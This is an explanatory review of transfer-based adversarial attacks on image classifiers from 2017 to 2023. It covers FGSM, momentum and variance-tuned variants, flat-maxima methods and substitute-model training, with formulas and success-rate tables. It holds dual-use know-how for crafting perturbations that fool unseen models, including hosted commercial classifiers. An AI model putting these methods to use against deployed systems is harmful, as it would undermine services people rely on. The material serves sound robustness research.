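# Transfer-based adversarial attacks, 2017 to 2023: how examples made on surrogate models came to fool unseen ones

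## What a transfer attack is, and what was known by early 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named these inputs and reported that an example computed on one neural network often made another network fail too, even one trained on different data. Researchers call this tendency transferability. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker exploits it by computing the change on a model they hold and submitting the result to a model they cannot inspect.

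Most of the work on such attacks between 2017 and 2023 used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. By early 2017 researchers had developed the basic attacks and made a few measurements of how well they transferred. They had also found that the attacks that worked best on the attacker's own model tended to transfer worst.

### Terms and measures

The model the attacker holds is the surrogate, $f_s$, and the unseen model is the target, $f_t$. The attacker starts from an image $x$ with true label $y$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to get the adversarial example $x^{adv} = x + \delta$. A budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value, so $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$, or equivalently $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. On the standard 0 to 255 scale, the usual budget is 16, about 6% of the range. *Adversarial examples in the physical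 world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used budgets up to 16 because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they see it at all.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model gives any wrong label, $f_t(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, $f_t(x^{adv}) = y^t$. This label is called the target class, but it is unrelated to the target model. On ImageNet, any of 999 labels counts as success for an untargeted attack, compared with just one for a targeted attack. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that other models rarely give targeted examples the attacker's chosen label, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020).

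The success rate over $N$ adversarial examples is the share that does its job on the target model:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise; for a targeted attack the condition becomes $f_t(x_i^{adv}) = y_i^t$. Some papers divide by a smaller number. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a fooling rate $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target model. The two rates can rank the same attacks differently, and they came close to doing so in the most influential early experiment.

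Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can't do this, but some can send the model inputs and read its outputs. A query attack uses those outputs to adjust the perturbation, often over a great many queries. A pure transfer attack sends the target model only the finished example.

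### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which training minimizes; for a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel value, showing how the loss changes when that value rises slightly. FGSM computes this gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, no perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

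Real networks bend, so a gradient measured at $x$ becomes a worse guide as the image moves away from $x$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore broke the move into small steps. They called the result the basic iterative method, and later papers mostly call it I-FGSM:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\right)\right\}$$

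Each round computes a fresh gradient at the current image and moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$. Clipping then keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the 0 to 255 range. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which gives 20 steps when $\varepsilon = 16$. Others set $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the total change to a pixel cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and $y^t$ replaces $y$, because the attacker wants a low loss on the wrong label.

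A toy case shows why any of this should work on a model the attacker has never touched. Take two linear classifiers on inputs of three numbers. Each computes a score $w \cdot x$ and gives the right label when the score is positive. The surrogate has weights $w_s = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and the target model has $w_t = (0.8, -1, -0.5)$. To push the surrogate's score down, a sign step adds $-\varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(w_s) = (-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$. The surrogate's score falls by $(1 + 2 + 0.5)\varepsilon = 3.5\varepsilon$. The same step lowers the target model's score by

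$$(0.8 + 1 - 0.5)\,\varepsilon = 1.3\,\varepsilon$$

An attacker who knew $w_t$ could have achieved $(0.8 + 1 + 0.5)\varepsilon = 2.3\varepsilon$. The third weight has opposite signs in the two models, so the attack pushes that coordinate the wrong way. This reduces the total by $2 \times 0.5\varepsilon$, because the third term subtracts $0.5\varepsilon$ instead of adding it.

For example, the surrogate scores the input $x = (1, 0.2, 0.4)$ at 0.8, and the target model scores it at 0.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the surrogate's score drops to $-0.075$ and its label flips, but the target model's score drops only to $+0.075$, so it still classifies the input correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.35$, both models misclassify it. An attack that fools the surrogate can therefore move the target model's score in the right direction and still fail to fool it, only because $\varepsilon$ is too small.

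Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point in general terms, that the perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient of the other model's loss and a large enough $\varepsilon$. They added that the effect of a sign step on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of input values, so many invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise has no such effect on average, because its expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero.

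The toy classifier is linear, so its gradient has the same direction everywhere, and I-FGSM ends at exactly the point FGSM reaches in one step. On a real network, any difference between the two attacks has to come from the network's curvature.

### The first measurements

The earliest transfer rates were modest. Szegedy and colleagues worked mainly on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and used a numerical optimiser to find the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong label. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise did not fool either network, even when it was larger than the perturbations.

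They then split the training images into two halves and trained identical networks on each. Examples from one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they increased the typical per-pixel perturbation from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size reached only 2.7%. A smallest-possible perturbation stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so it fails on a model whose boundary is slightly further away. The same thing happened with the toy input at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and it is a good reason for transfer attacks to use the whole perturbation budget.

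Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an example made for the deep one, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that ordinary networks all resemble one underlying linear classifier. This was the first of several theories of transfer.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer in other types of model as well as neural networks. They trained five models of each type on separate portions of MNIST and tested adversarial examples made on one model against the others. More than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between deep networks. Examples also transferred between types: a support vector machine mislabelled 91.43% of those made on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree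 mislabelled 87.42%. Deep networks were the most resistant to examples made on other models, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source.

Success rates in these digit experiments are a poor guide to how well attacks work on ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs. The FGSM budgets were typically 0.25 to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 64 to 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is four or more times the 16 customary for ImageNet. MNIST digits stay legible under such large changes because the images are close to pure black and white.

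### Training a substitute by asking the target model

An attacker needs a surrogate from somewhere. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker with no large training set and no knowledge of the target model, who can submit inputs and read back labels. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Collect a small set of plausible inputs, $S_0$.
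2. Ask the target model to label them.
3. Train a local network, the substitute $F$, on those labels.
4. For each input $x$, create a new one, $x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)])$. Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target model's label for $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ records how the substitute's output for that label changes with each pixel.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and go back to step 2.

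The fourth step adds new queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, because labels there help locate the decision boundary. The query set doubles with each round. After the last round, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and relies on the resulting examples transferring to the target.

They tried this on a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and six rounds, they trained a substitute that reached 81.20% accuracy, compared with 94.97% for the hosted model. The hosted model still mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting examples. They started a second substitute from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. It reached only 67.00% accuracy, but the hosted model mislabelled 78.72% of its examples, so evidently a substitute doesn't have to be very accurate for the attack to work. With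 logistic regression substitutes and 800 queries each, the same group made digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples.

This is a hybrid of transfer and query attacks. The perturbation is made on a surrogate, but the surrogate is trained on labels obtained by querying the target model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set the approach aside for ImageNet, arguing that it needs the target model's full confidence scores and an enormous number of queries. They were wrong about the confidence scores, since Papernot and colleagues used only labels. Their worry about queries is more serious, because a few thousand were enough for ten digits, but nobody had shown that a similar number would be enough for a thousand classes of photograph. Later ImageNet work mostly avoids the question by using a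 surrogate already trained on the same public data, which requires no queries to the target model.

### The stronger attack that transferred worse

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that I-FGSM does worse than FGSM on unseen models, even though it beats FGSM on the surrogate. They trained four closely related ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Google's Inception v3 CNN that differed only in their random starting point and the order of training images, a third copy with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They made adversarial examples on each model from 1,000 images, with a budget of 16, and tested them on the other three.

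They compared FGSM and I-FGSM with a third attack, the iterative least-likely-class method. It takes the same small steps but heads for the label the surrogate considers least probable. Although that makes it a targeted attack in construction, the experiment counted any wrong label as a success. For examples made on the first Inception v3 and tried on the second, the results were:

| Measure (%) | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative least-likely class |
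|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's own error rate | 65 | 78 | 100 |
| Second model's error rate, counting only examples that had fooled the surrogate | 56 | 46 | 13 |
| Second model's error rate, counting all examples | 52 | 51 | 32 |

The first two rows show opposite patterns, and this is the result researchers remembered. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods "tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but said they had not looked into it further.

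The third row, in an appendix, weakens the case somewhat. When every example is counted, I-FGSM trails FGSM by only one point. Selection is the likely reason, since FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images, which are probably the easy ones, and easy images transfer. The gap for the least-likely-class attack remains, and this row may understate it by including images that the second model would have mislabelled anyway (a standard Inception v3 gets about 22% of clean images wrong). The difference between FGSM and I-FGSM is also larger under a stricter test, which counts the model as fooled only when the true label is not among its top five guesses. On that test, FGSM scores 28% and I-FGSM 17%.

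Later results mostly support the finding. Dong and colleagues ran FGSM and I-FGSM on four surrogates and tested each against six other models, three of which had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples to make them resistant. FGSM transferred better in 22 of the 24 pairings, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. From Inception v3 to a 152-layer ResNet, another CNN, FGSM succeeded 25.3% of the time and I-FGSM 16.2%, though on Inception v3 itself they scored 72.3% and 100%. The effect is real but not universal, and it is smaller for untargeted attacks than the most quoted figures suggest.

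Attackers still had to trade strength against transferability. FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM partly because it is crude. It applies a single gradient over a distance at which that gradient no longer holds, and often fails even on the surrogate. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's curvature closely, including any curvature specific to that network. The team that won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference called this trade-off "well-known" in the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), and said that one-step examples "underfit" the model.

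The vocabulary of transfer attacks and many of the remedies for poor transfer came from ordinary machine learning. If an adversarial example can overfit its surrogate the way a model overfits its training data, the standard remedies for overfitting are worth trying, such as a steadier optimiser, varied inputs, or several models instead of one.

### The main methods, 2017 to 2023

Gu and colleagues write the problem that most of these methods share as

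$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \mathbb{E}_T\left[\ell\left(f_s(T(x + \delta)),\, y\right)\right]$$

where $T$ is a transformation of the image, often random, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ averages over its versions. A method can change the transformation $T$, the loss $\ell$, the surrogate $f_s$ or the procedure that searches for the maximum. A separate family trains a second network to produce perturbations directly. The list below draws on their survey and on *SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks. Its dates may be off by a year, since many of the papers circulated before a conference published them.

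- **2017:** momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM); ensembles fused at the logits, a classifier's raw class scores
- **2018:** transferable adversarial perturbations; generative adversarial perturbations
- **2019:** diverse inputs; translation invariance; scale invariance
- **2020:** skip gradient method; linear backpropagation; resized diverse inputs
- **2021:** variance tuning; adversarial transformation transfer attack; feature importance-aware attack; logit loss for targeted attacks
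- **2022:** neuron attribution-based attack; object-based diverse input; reverse adversarial perturbation
- **2023:** path-augmented method; structure invariant transformation

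## Steadier gradients: momentum, variance tuning and flat maxima

Between 2017 and 2023, many researchers tried to stop I-FGSM from overfitting its surrogate by changing how it computes or combines gradients. Most of them reasoned from the analogy with overfitting in model training, which Dong and colleagues spelled out in 2017. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, matched up the parts:

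| Training a model | Making an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Parameters that the optimiser adjusts | Pixel values of the image |
| Training data | The surrogate |
| Test data | Unseen target models |
| Good results on new data | Transferability |

If the analogy holds, extra steps should eventually hurt transfer even as the example fits the surrogate more closely. The analogy is strained in one respect, though, because models usually train on thousands or millions of items, while an adversarial example made on one surrogate has a single training item, the surrogate itself. An attacker with only that surrogate can't add data in the ordinary sense, so the obvious thing left to improve is the optimiser.

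### Momentum

Momentum is a technique from the 1960s for speeding up optimisation. The optimiser keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient. Directions that keep reversing mostly cancel out, and directions that persist build up. Dong and colleagues added this to I-FGSM and called the result MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method:

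1. Start from the clean image, with the running total $g_0$ at zero and a step size of $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current image and divide it by the sum of its absolute values.
3. Multiply the old total by a decay factor $\mu$ and add the new gradient.
4. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are complete.

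In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The division in step 2 keeps one large gradient from dominating the others, since gradient size varies a lot between steps. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives I-FGSM. At the usual setting, $\mu = 1$, earlier gradients don't decay, so $g_{t+1}$ is the unweighted sum of all gradients so far.

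A pixel value might have normalised gradients of +0.6, −0.4, +0.6 and −0.4 over four steps (real entries would be far smaller, but only their relative sizes matter here). I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With $\mu = 1$, MI-FGSM uses the signs of the running totals, which are 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. These are all positive, so it moves the pixel up four times, a total change of 6.4 on the 0 to 255 scale at a step size of 1.6. The example uses the same gradients for both methods, but in a real attack they would change as the two images drifted apart.

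Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images that all of their models classified correctly, with a budget of 16, ten steps and a decay factor of 1.0. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, they obtained these success rates:

| Target model (%) | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
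| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Three adversarially trained models | 4.8 to 11.3 | 4.1 to 7.5 | 7.8 to 15.2 |

MI-FGSM beat FGSM and I-FGSM in all 24 pairings of a surrogate with an unseen model, so attackers no longer had to choose between FGSM's transferability and I-FGSM's strength. It remained weak against adversarially trained models, where its highest success rate from a single surrogate was 26.1%. Making examples on several surrogates together raised those rates considerably.

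The same group varied the settings to test the effect of momentum. As they raised the decay factor from 0 to 2, success on unseen models rose until the factor was near 1.0, then fell. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually declined while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This decline is expected under the overfitting analogy and is probably the most direct evidence for it in their experiments. Success rates on the surrogate can't show the overfitting, since both attacks reach 100% there and a closer fit can't raise the rate further.

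It is less clear why momentum helps. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that MI-FGSM's direction was steadier. They suggested that each model has small regions near an image where it alone gives a wrong answer, and that a greedy attack gets stuck in these regions while a steadier one moves through them.

They also mentioned that steady directions may simply produce larger perturbations. An attack can leave many pixels well short of the budget. The pixel in the worked example stayed at zero under I-FGSM and moved by 6.4 under MI-FGSM. Larger changes generally transfer better, so some of the gain could come from using more of the budget. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

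### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM became the standard starting point for transfer attacks partly because it won a public contest. The NIPS 2017 competition had one track for untargeted attacks, one for targeted attacks and one for defences. Its organisers supplied 5,000 images resembling those in ImageNet and set perturbation budgets between 4 and 16. Each attack made one adversarial example per image, and the organisers ran them all through every submitted defence, so attackers had to fool models they had not seen. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks by using MI-FGSM against several surrogates at once. They used ten steps for the untargeted track and 20 or 40 for the targeted one.

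Later researchers reused the test settings from the contest and the winners' paper. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, copied the budget of 16, the ten steps and the step size of 1.6. Lin and colleagues said they did too, but printed 16 steps, which does not fit that step size. Both groups also used the contest's three best defences as targets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still used a budget of 16 and ten steps for untargeted attacks when they compared more than a hundred methods.

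Shared settings make papers easier to compare, but these have drawbacks. Most published success rates were measured with a budget of 16, the top of the contest's range, and so with the most visible perturbations the contest allowed. Ten steps also suit attacks that work quickly, and at least one later method had an advantage only after hundreds of steps.

Scores from different papers vary even when the settings match. For MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4, Dong and colleagues reported 48.8%, Wang and He 43.6%, and Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, 54.3%. All three used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16, ten steps and a decay factor of 1.0. Each group drew its own images, which is probably one cause of the variation. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the attacks, and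 only comparisons within a paper are much use.

### Looking ahead

If momentum helps, a better form of momentum might help more. Nesterov's accelerated gradient, published in 1983, relies on the fact that the running total is about to carry the optimiser forward anyway. It therefore measures the gradient at the place where the optimiser is heading. Lin and colleagues built this into MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM. It first makes a provisional jump,

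$$x_t^{nes} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

and then computes the gradient at $x_t^{nes}$ instead of $x_t^{adv}$. Everything else stays the same, including the cost of one gradient per step. Lin and colleagues expected the look-ahead to correct the direction early and so help the attack escape poor local maxima. (They introduced it alongside a separate idea, averaging over darkened copies of the image.)

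Taken literally, the formula produces almost no jump. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so dividing a gradient by the sum of its absolute values leaves entries with an average size of 1/268,203. Even after nine steps, the jump would move a typical pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. Working code presumably makes the jump much larger, for instance by dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum. MI-FGSM doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the sign of $g_t$.

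Wang and He compared NI-FGSM with MI-FGSM on four surrogates. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, NI-FGSM succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM, and it did better in 11 of the 12 pairings with normally trained target models. Against adversarially trained models it did worse in 9 of 12, though usually by only about a percentage point. The benefit of looking ahead therefore did not carry over to models trained differently from the surrogate.

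Yin and colleagues tried Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients, $m$, and another of their squares, $v$, and moves along $m/\sqrt{v}$, which gives relatively larger steps to values whose gradients have been small. A sign-based attack would lose this rescaling, because dividing $m$ by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Yin and colleagues therefore dropped the sign, used steps of shrinking length and clipped the result to the budget. For examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, the success rate rose from MI-FGSM's 54.3% to 60.7%. For those made on Inception-ResNet v2 and tested on Inception v3, it rose by only 1.1 points.

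These results fit the overfitting analogy less well than the papers suggest. Nesterov's method and Adam mainly speed up optimization. A model that minimizes its training loss faster doesn't necessarily do better on new data, and similarly, an attack that increases the surrogate's loss more efficiently could just as well overfit sooner.

### Averaging the gradients nearby

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM take gradients only along the path of the attack. Wang and He's variance tuning also samples the area around it. For an image $x$, they draw $N$ random perturbations $r_i$, with each entry between $-\beta\varepsilon$ and $+\beta\varepsilon$, and compute

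$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

They call this the gradient variance, but it isn't a variance in the statistical sense. It is the difference between the average gradient of the neighbourhood and the gradient at the centre. At each step, the attack adds the $V$ from the previous image to the current gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y) + V(x_{t-1}^{adv})}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y) + V(x_{t-1}^{adv})\|_1}$$

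Suppose that one pixel's gradient was −0.4 at the previous image but averaged +0.1 over nearby images. Then $V$ is +0.5. If the current gradient is −0.3, adding $V$ gives +0.2, so the pixel's contribution changes sign.

Variance tuning is roughly momentum applied to gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. If $V$ came from the current image, the two gradients at the image itself would cancel and leave only the average over its neighbours. $V$ comes from the previous image instead, but successive images are close together, so the result is similar.

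Wang and He got these results using Inception v3 as the surrogate, with $N = 20$ and $\beta = 1.5$. VMI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with variance tuning, and VNI-FGSM is NI-FGSM with variance tuning.

| Target model (%) | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.6 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 76.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.4 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 41.3 | 66.0 |
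| Adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version) | 13.1 | 32.8 | 13.5 | 35.0 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 18.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from looking ahead, and they extend to adversarially trained models, but the attack computes 21 gradients per step instead of one. Wang and He found that success rose quickly as $N$ increased to 20 and slowly after that. Even a small neighbourhood, with $\beta = 0.2$ (about three brightness levels), improved transfer markedly. Success on normally trained models peaked at $\beta = 1.5$, while success on adversarially trained models was still rising at that value.

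The paper's abstract wrongly reports an improvement "by 85.1%" over the best earlier attack on nine defences. The earlier attack's average success rate was 85.1% and the new attack's was 90.1%, a gain of five percentage points.

Wang and He justified their method by analogy with variance reduction in stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. The analogy is loose, because training gradients vary partly due to the random batch of data used at each step. A fixed image on a fixed surrogate gives the same gradient every time, so there is no such noise to remove. A closer parallel might be training on slightly altered copies of the data, a standard remedy for overfitting.

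### Flat maxima

Research on why trained networks generalise gives another reason to look at neighbouring points. An optimiser can end at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply, or at a flat one, where the loss barely changes. Several studies found that models at flat minima tend to do better on new data. An untargeted attack raises the loss instead of lowering it, so the counterpart is a flat maximum, an adversarial example whose loss is high and stays high, or changes little, throughout the region around it.

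Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, argued that adversarial examples on broad plateaus of the surrogate's loss should transfer better. They compared a surrogate with a copy whose parameters had changed slightly. If an example sits on a narrow peak, the change can move the peak away and leave the example with a low loss. The loss of an example on a broad plateau changes little.

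Suppose the surrogate's loss near one adversarial example is $5 - 50s^2$, where $s$ is the distance from the peak, and near another it is $4 - 2s^2$. An attack that only maximises the loss will produce the first, which has the higher but sharper peak. If the target model's loss has the same shape but each peak is shifted by 0.3, the sharp example's loss falls to $5 - 4.5 = 0.5$, and the flat example's only to $4 - 0.18 = 3.82$. If the target model gives a wrong answer whenever the loss exceeds 2, only the flat example fools it.

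The argument depends on how target models differ from the surrogate. It works well for a linear classifier, where changing the weights by a small amount $\Delta$ changes the score by $\Delta \cdot x$, and a small shift of the input can produce exactly the same change. The same is not guaranteed for deep networks, and a vision transformer is not a CNN with slightly altered parameters. Qin and colleagues assume in their diagram that the loss surfaces of two different designs resemble shifted copies of each other, but whether they do is an empirical question.

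Their method is called RAP, for reverse adversarial perturbation. In the untargeted case it aims for

$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} J(x^{adv} + n,\, y)$$

At each step, an inner search looks for the small change that most weakens the attack. The attack then computes its gradient at this weakened point and uses it to update the adversarial example. Qin and colleagues found that RAP at first did slightly worse than the attacks it modified but later overtook them, so they added a version that runs an ordinary attack for the first 100 of 400 steps. With ten inner steps in each of the remaining 300, this takes about 3,400 gradients per image, against ten for standard MI-FGSM. They reported a 22% improvement over the comparison method in targeted attacks on Google's image-recognition service.

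At the settings Qin and colleagues mostly used, however, an adversarial example can't have a high loss everywhere in its neighbourhood, as the formula appears to require. The inner search may change each pixel by up to 16, which is also the attack's whole budget, so the neighbourhood includes the original image, which the surrogate normally classifies correctly. RAP may still find regions that are flatter than usual, and their plots of the loss along random directions suggest that it does.

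### Penalising the gradient

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, defined flatness by the size of the gradient. For two adversarial examples made from the same image, they assumed that the one with the smaller maximum gradient in its neighbourhood would probably transfer better. That gives the objective

$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[ J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \cdot \max_{x' \text{ near } x^{adv}} \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 \right]$$

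where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Finding the largest gradient nearby is impractical, so Ge and colleagues sampled a random neighbour $x'$ and used both the loss and the gradient norm at that point.

That still leaves the gradient of a gradient norm, which involves the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. For an image this table would have billions of entries. Ge and colleagues avoided it with a standard approximation. Let $v$ be the direction of steepest descent at $x'$, scaled to length one. The gradient of the penalised loss is $\nabla J(x') + \lambda H v$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and two ordinary gradients give

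$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla J(x' + \alpha v) - \nabla J(x')}{\alpha}$$

Substituting this and writing $\delta = \lambda/\alpha$ (here a weight, not the perturbation) leaves

$$(1 - \delta)\,\nabla J(x') + \delta\,\nabla J(x' + \alpha v)$$

So the penalty amounts to mixing the gradient at a neighbour with another taken a short step downhill. The full attack, PGN (penalizing gradient norm), averages this mixture over 20 random neighbours, with $\delta = 0.5$, and feeds the average into MI-FGSM. It needs 40 gradients per step, or 400 over the usual ten steps.

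In an early test with Inception v3 as the surrogate, Ge and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind raised average success on seven unseen models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. They took this as strong support for the link between flatness and transfer, and claimed to be the first to validate it empirically. The test most directly supports the narrower claim that adding the penalty helps. PGN's neighbours may lie up to 48 brightness levels away, three times the attack's budget, which is a long way for a region described as local.

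### How much flatness explains

The paper *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* reads RAP and PGN together as evidence of a positive link between flatness and transfer, but both attacks change more than flatness.<br>

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate and averaged success over 13 models, including the surrogate. GNP, which penalises the gradient norm at the current image, scored 43.6%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. GRA has no such penalty. It averages gradients over random neighbours and takes smaller steps on pixels whose update direction keeps flipping, and it scored 67.9%. PGN, which uses both neighbours and a penalty, scored 70.6%. Most of PGN's advantage therefore seems to come from sampling neighbours, with the penalty adding a little.

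Defenders of flatness have a reasonable reply. The average of the neighbours' gradients is the gradient of their average loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) = \nabla_x \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x + r_i, y)\right]$$

An attack that follows the average gradient over nearby points climbs a smoothed version of the loss, in which narrow peaks shrink and broad ones survive. Averaging is therefore a way of looking for flat maxima, if "flat" means that the loss is high on average nearby. The 2024 paper on expected flatness builds its attack, MEF, on a related idea, and MEF had the highest average success rate of any gradient-based attack in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The results are evidence against a small gradient at one point as the explanation for transfer, but they are compatible with a high average loss over a region.

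### Newer optimisers

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) objected to the sign function used in nearly all of these attacks, which moves every pixel by the same amount however weak the evidence for moving it. Methods that follow gradient signs can also fail to converge, even on simple convex problems. Their attack, AdaMI, divides each entry of the running total by the square root of a moving average of its past squares. If the average covers only the latest value, the division leaves just the sign, and AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM.

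They proved that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave, meaning it has no separate local peaks, and argued that this is a fair assumption within a small budget. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why these attacks overfit, which is that the surrogate's loss has many poor local maxima within that same budget.

Tao and colleagues made their examples on a 34-layer ResNet with a budget of 8. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how much the altered images differ from the originals (lower means closer).

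| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (%) | Success on Swin-T, a vision transformer (%) | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8 | 26.0 | 30.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 38.1 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.4 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| RAP | 50.3 | 38.5 | 68.0 |
| PGN | 59.5 | 44.8 | 56.4 |

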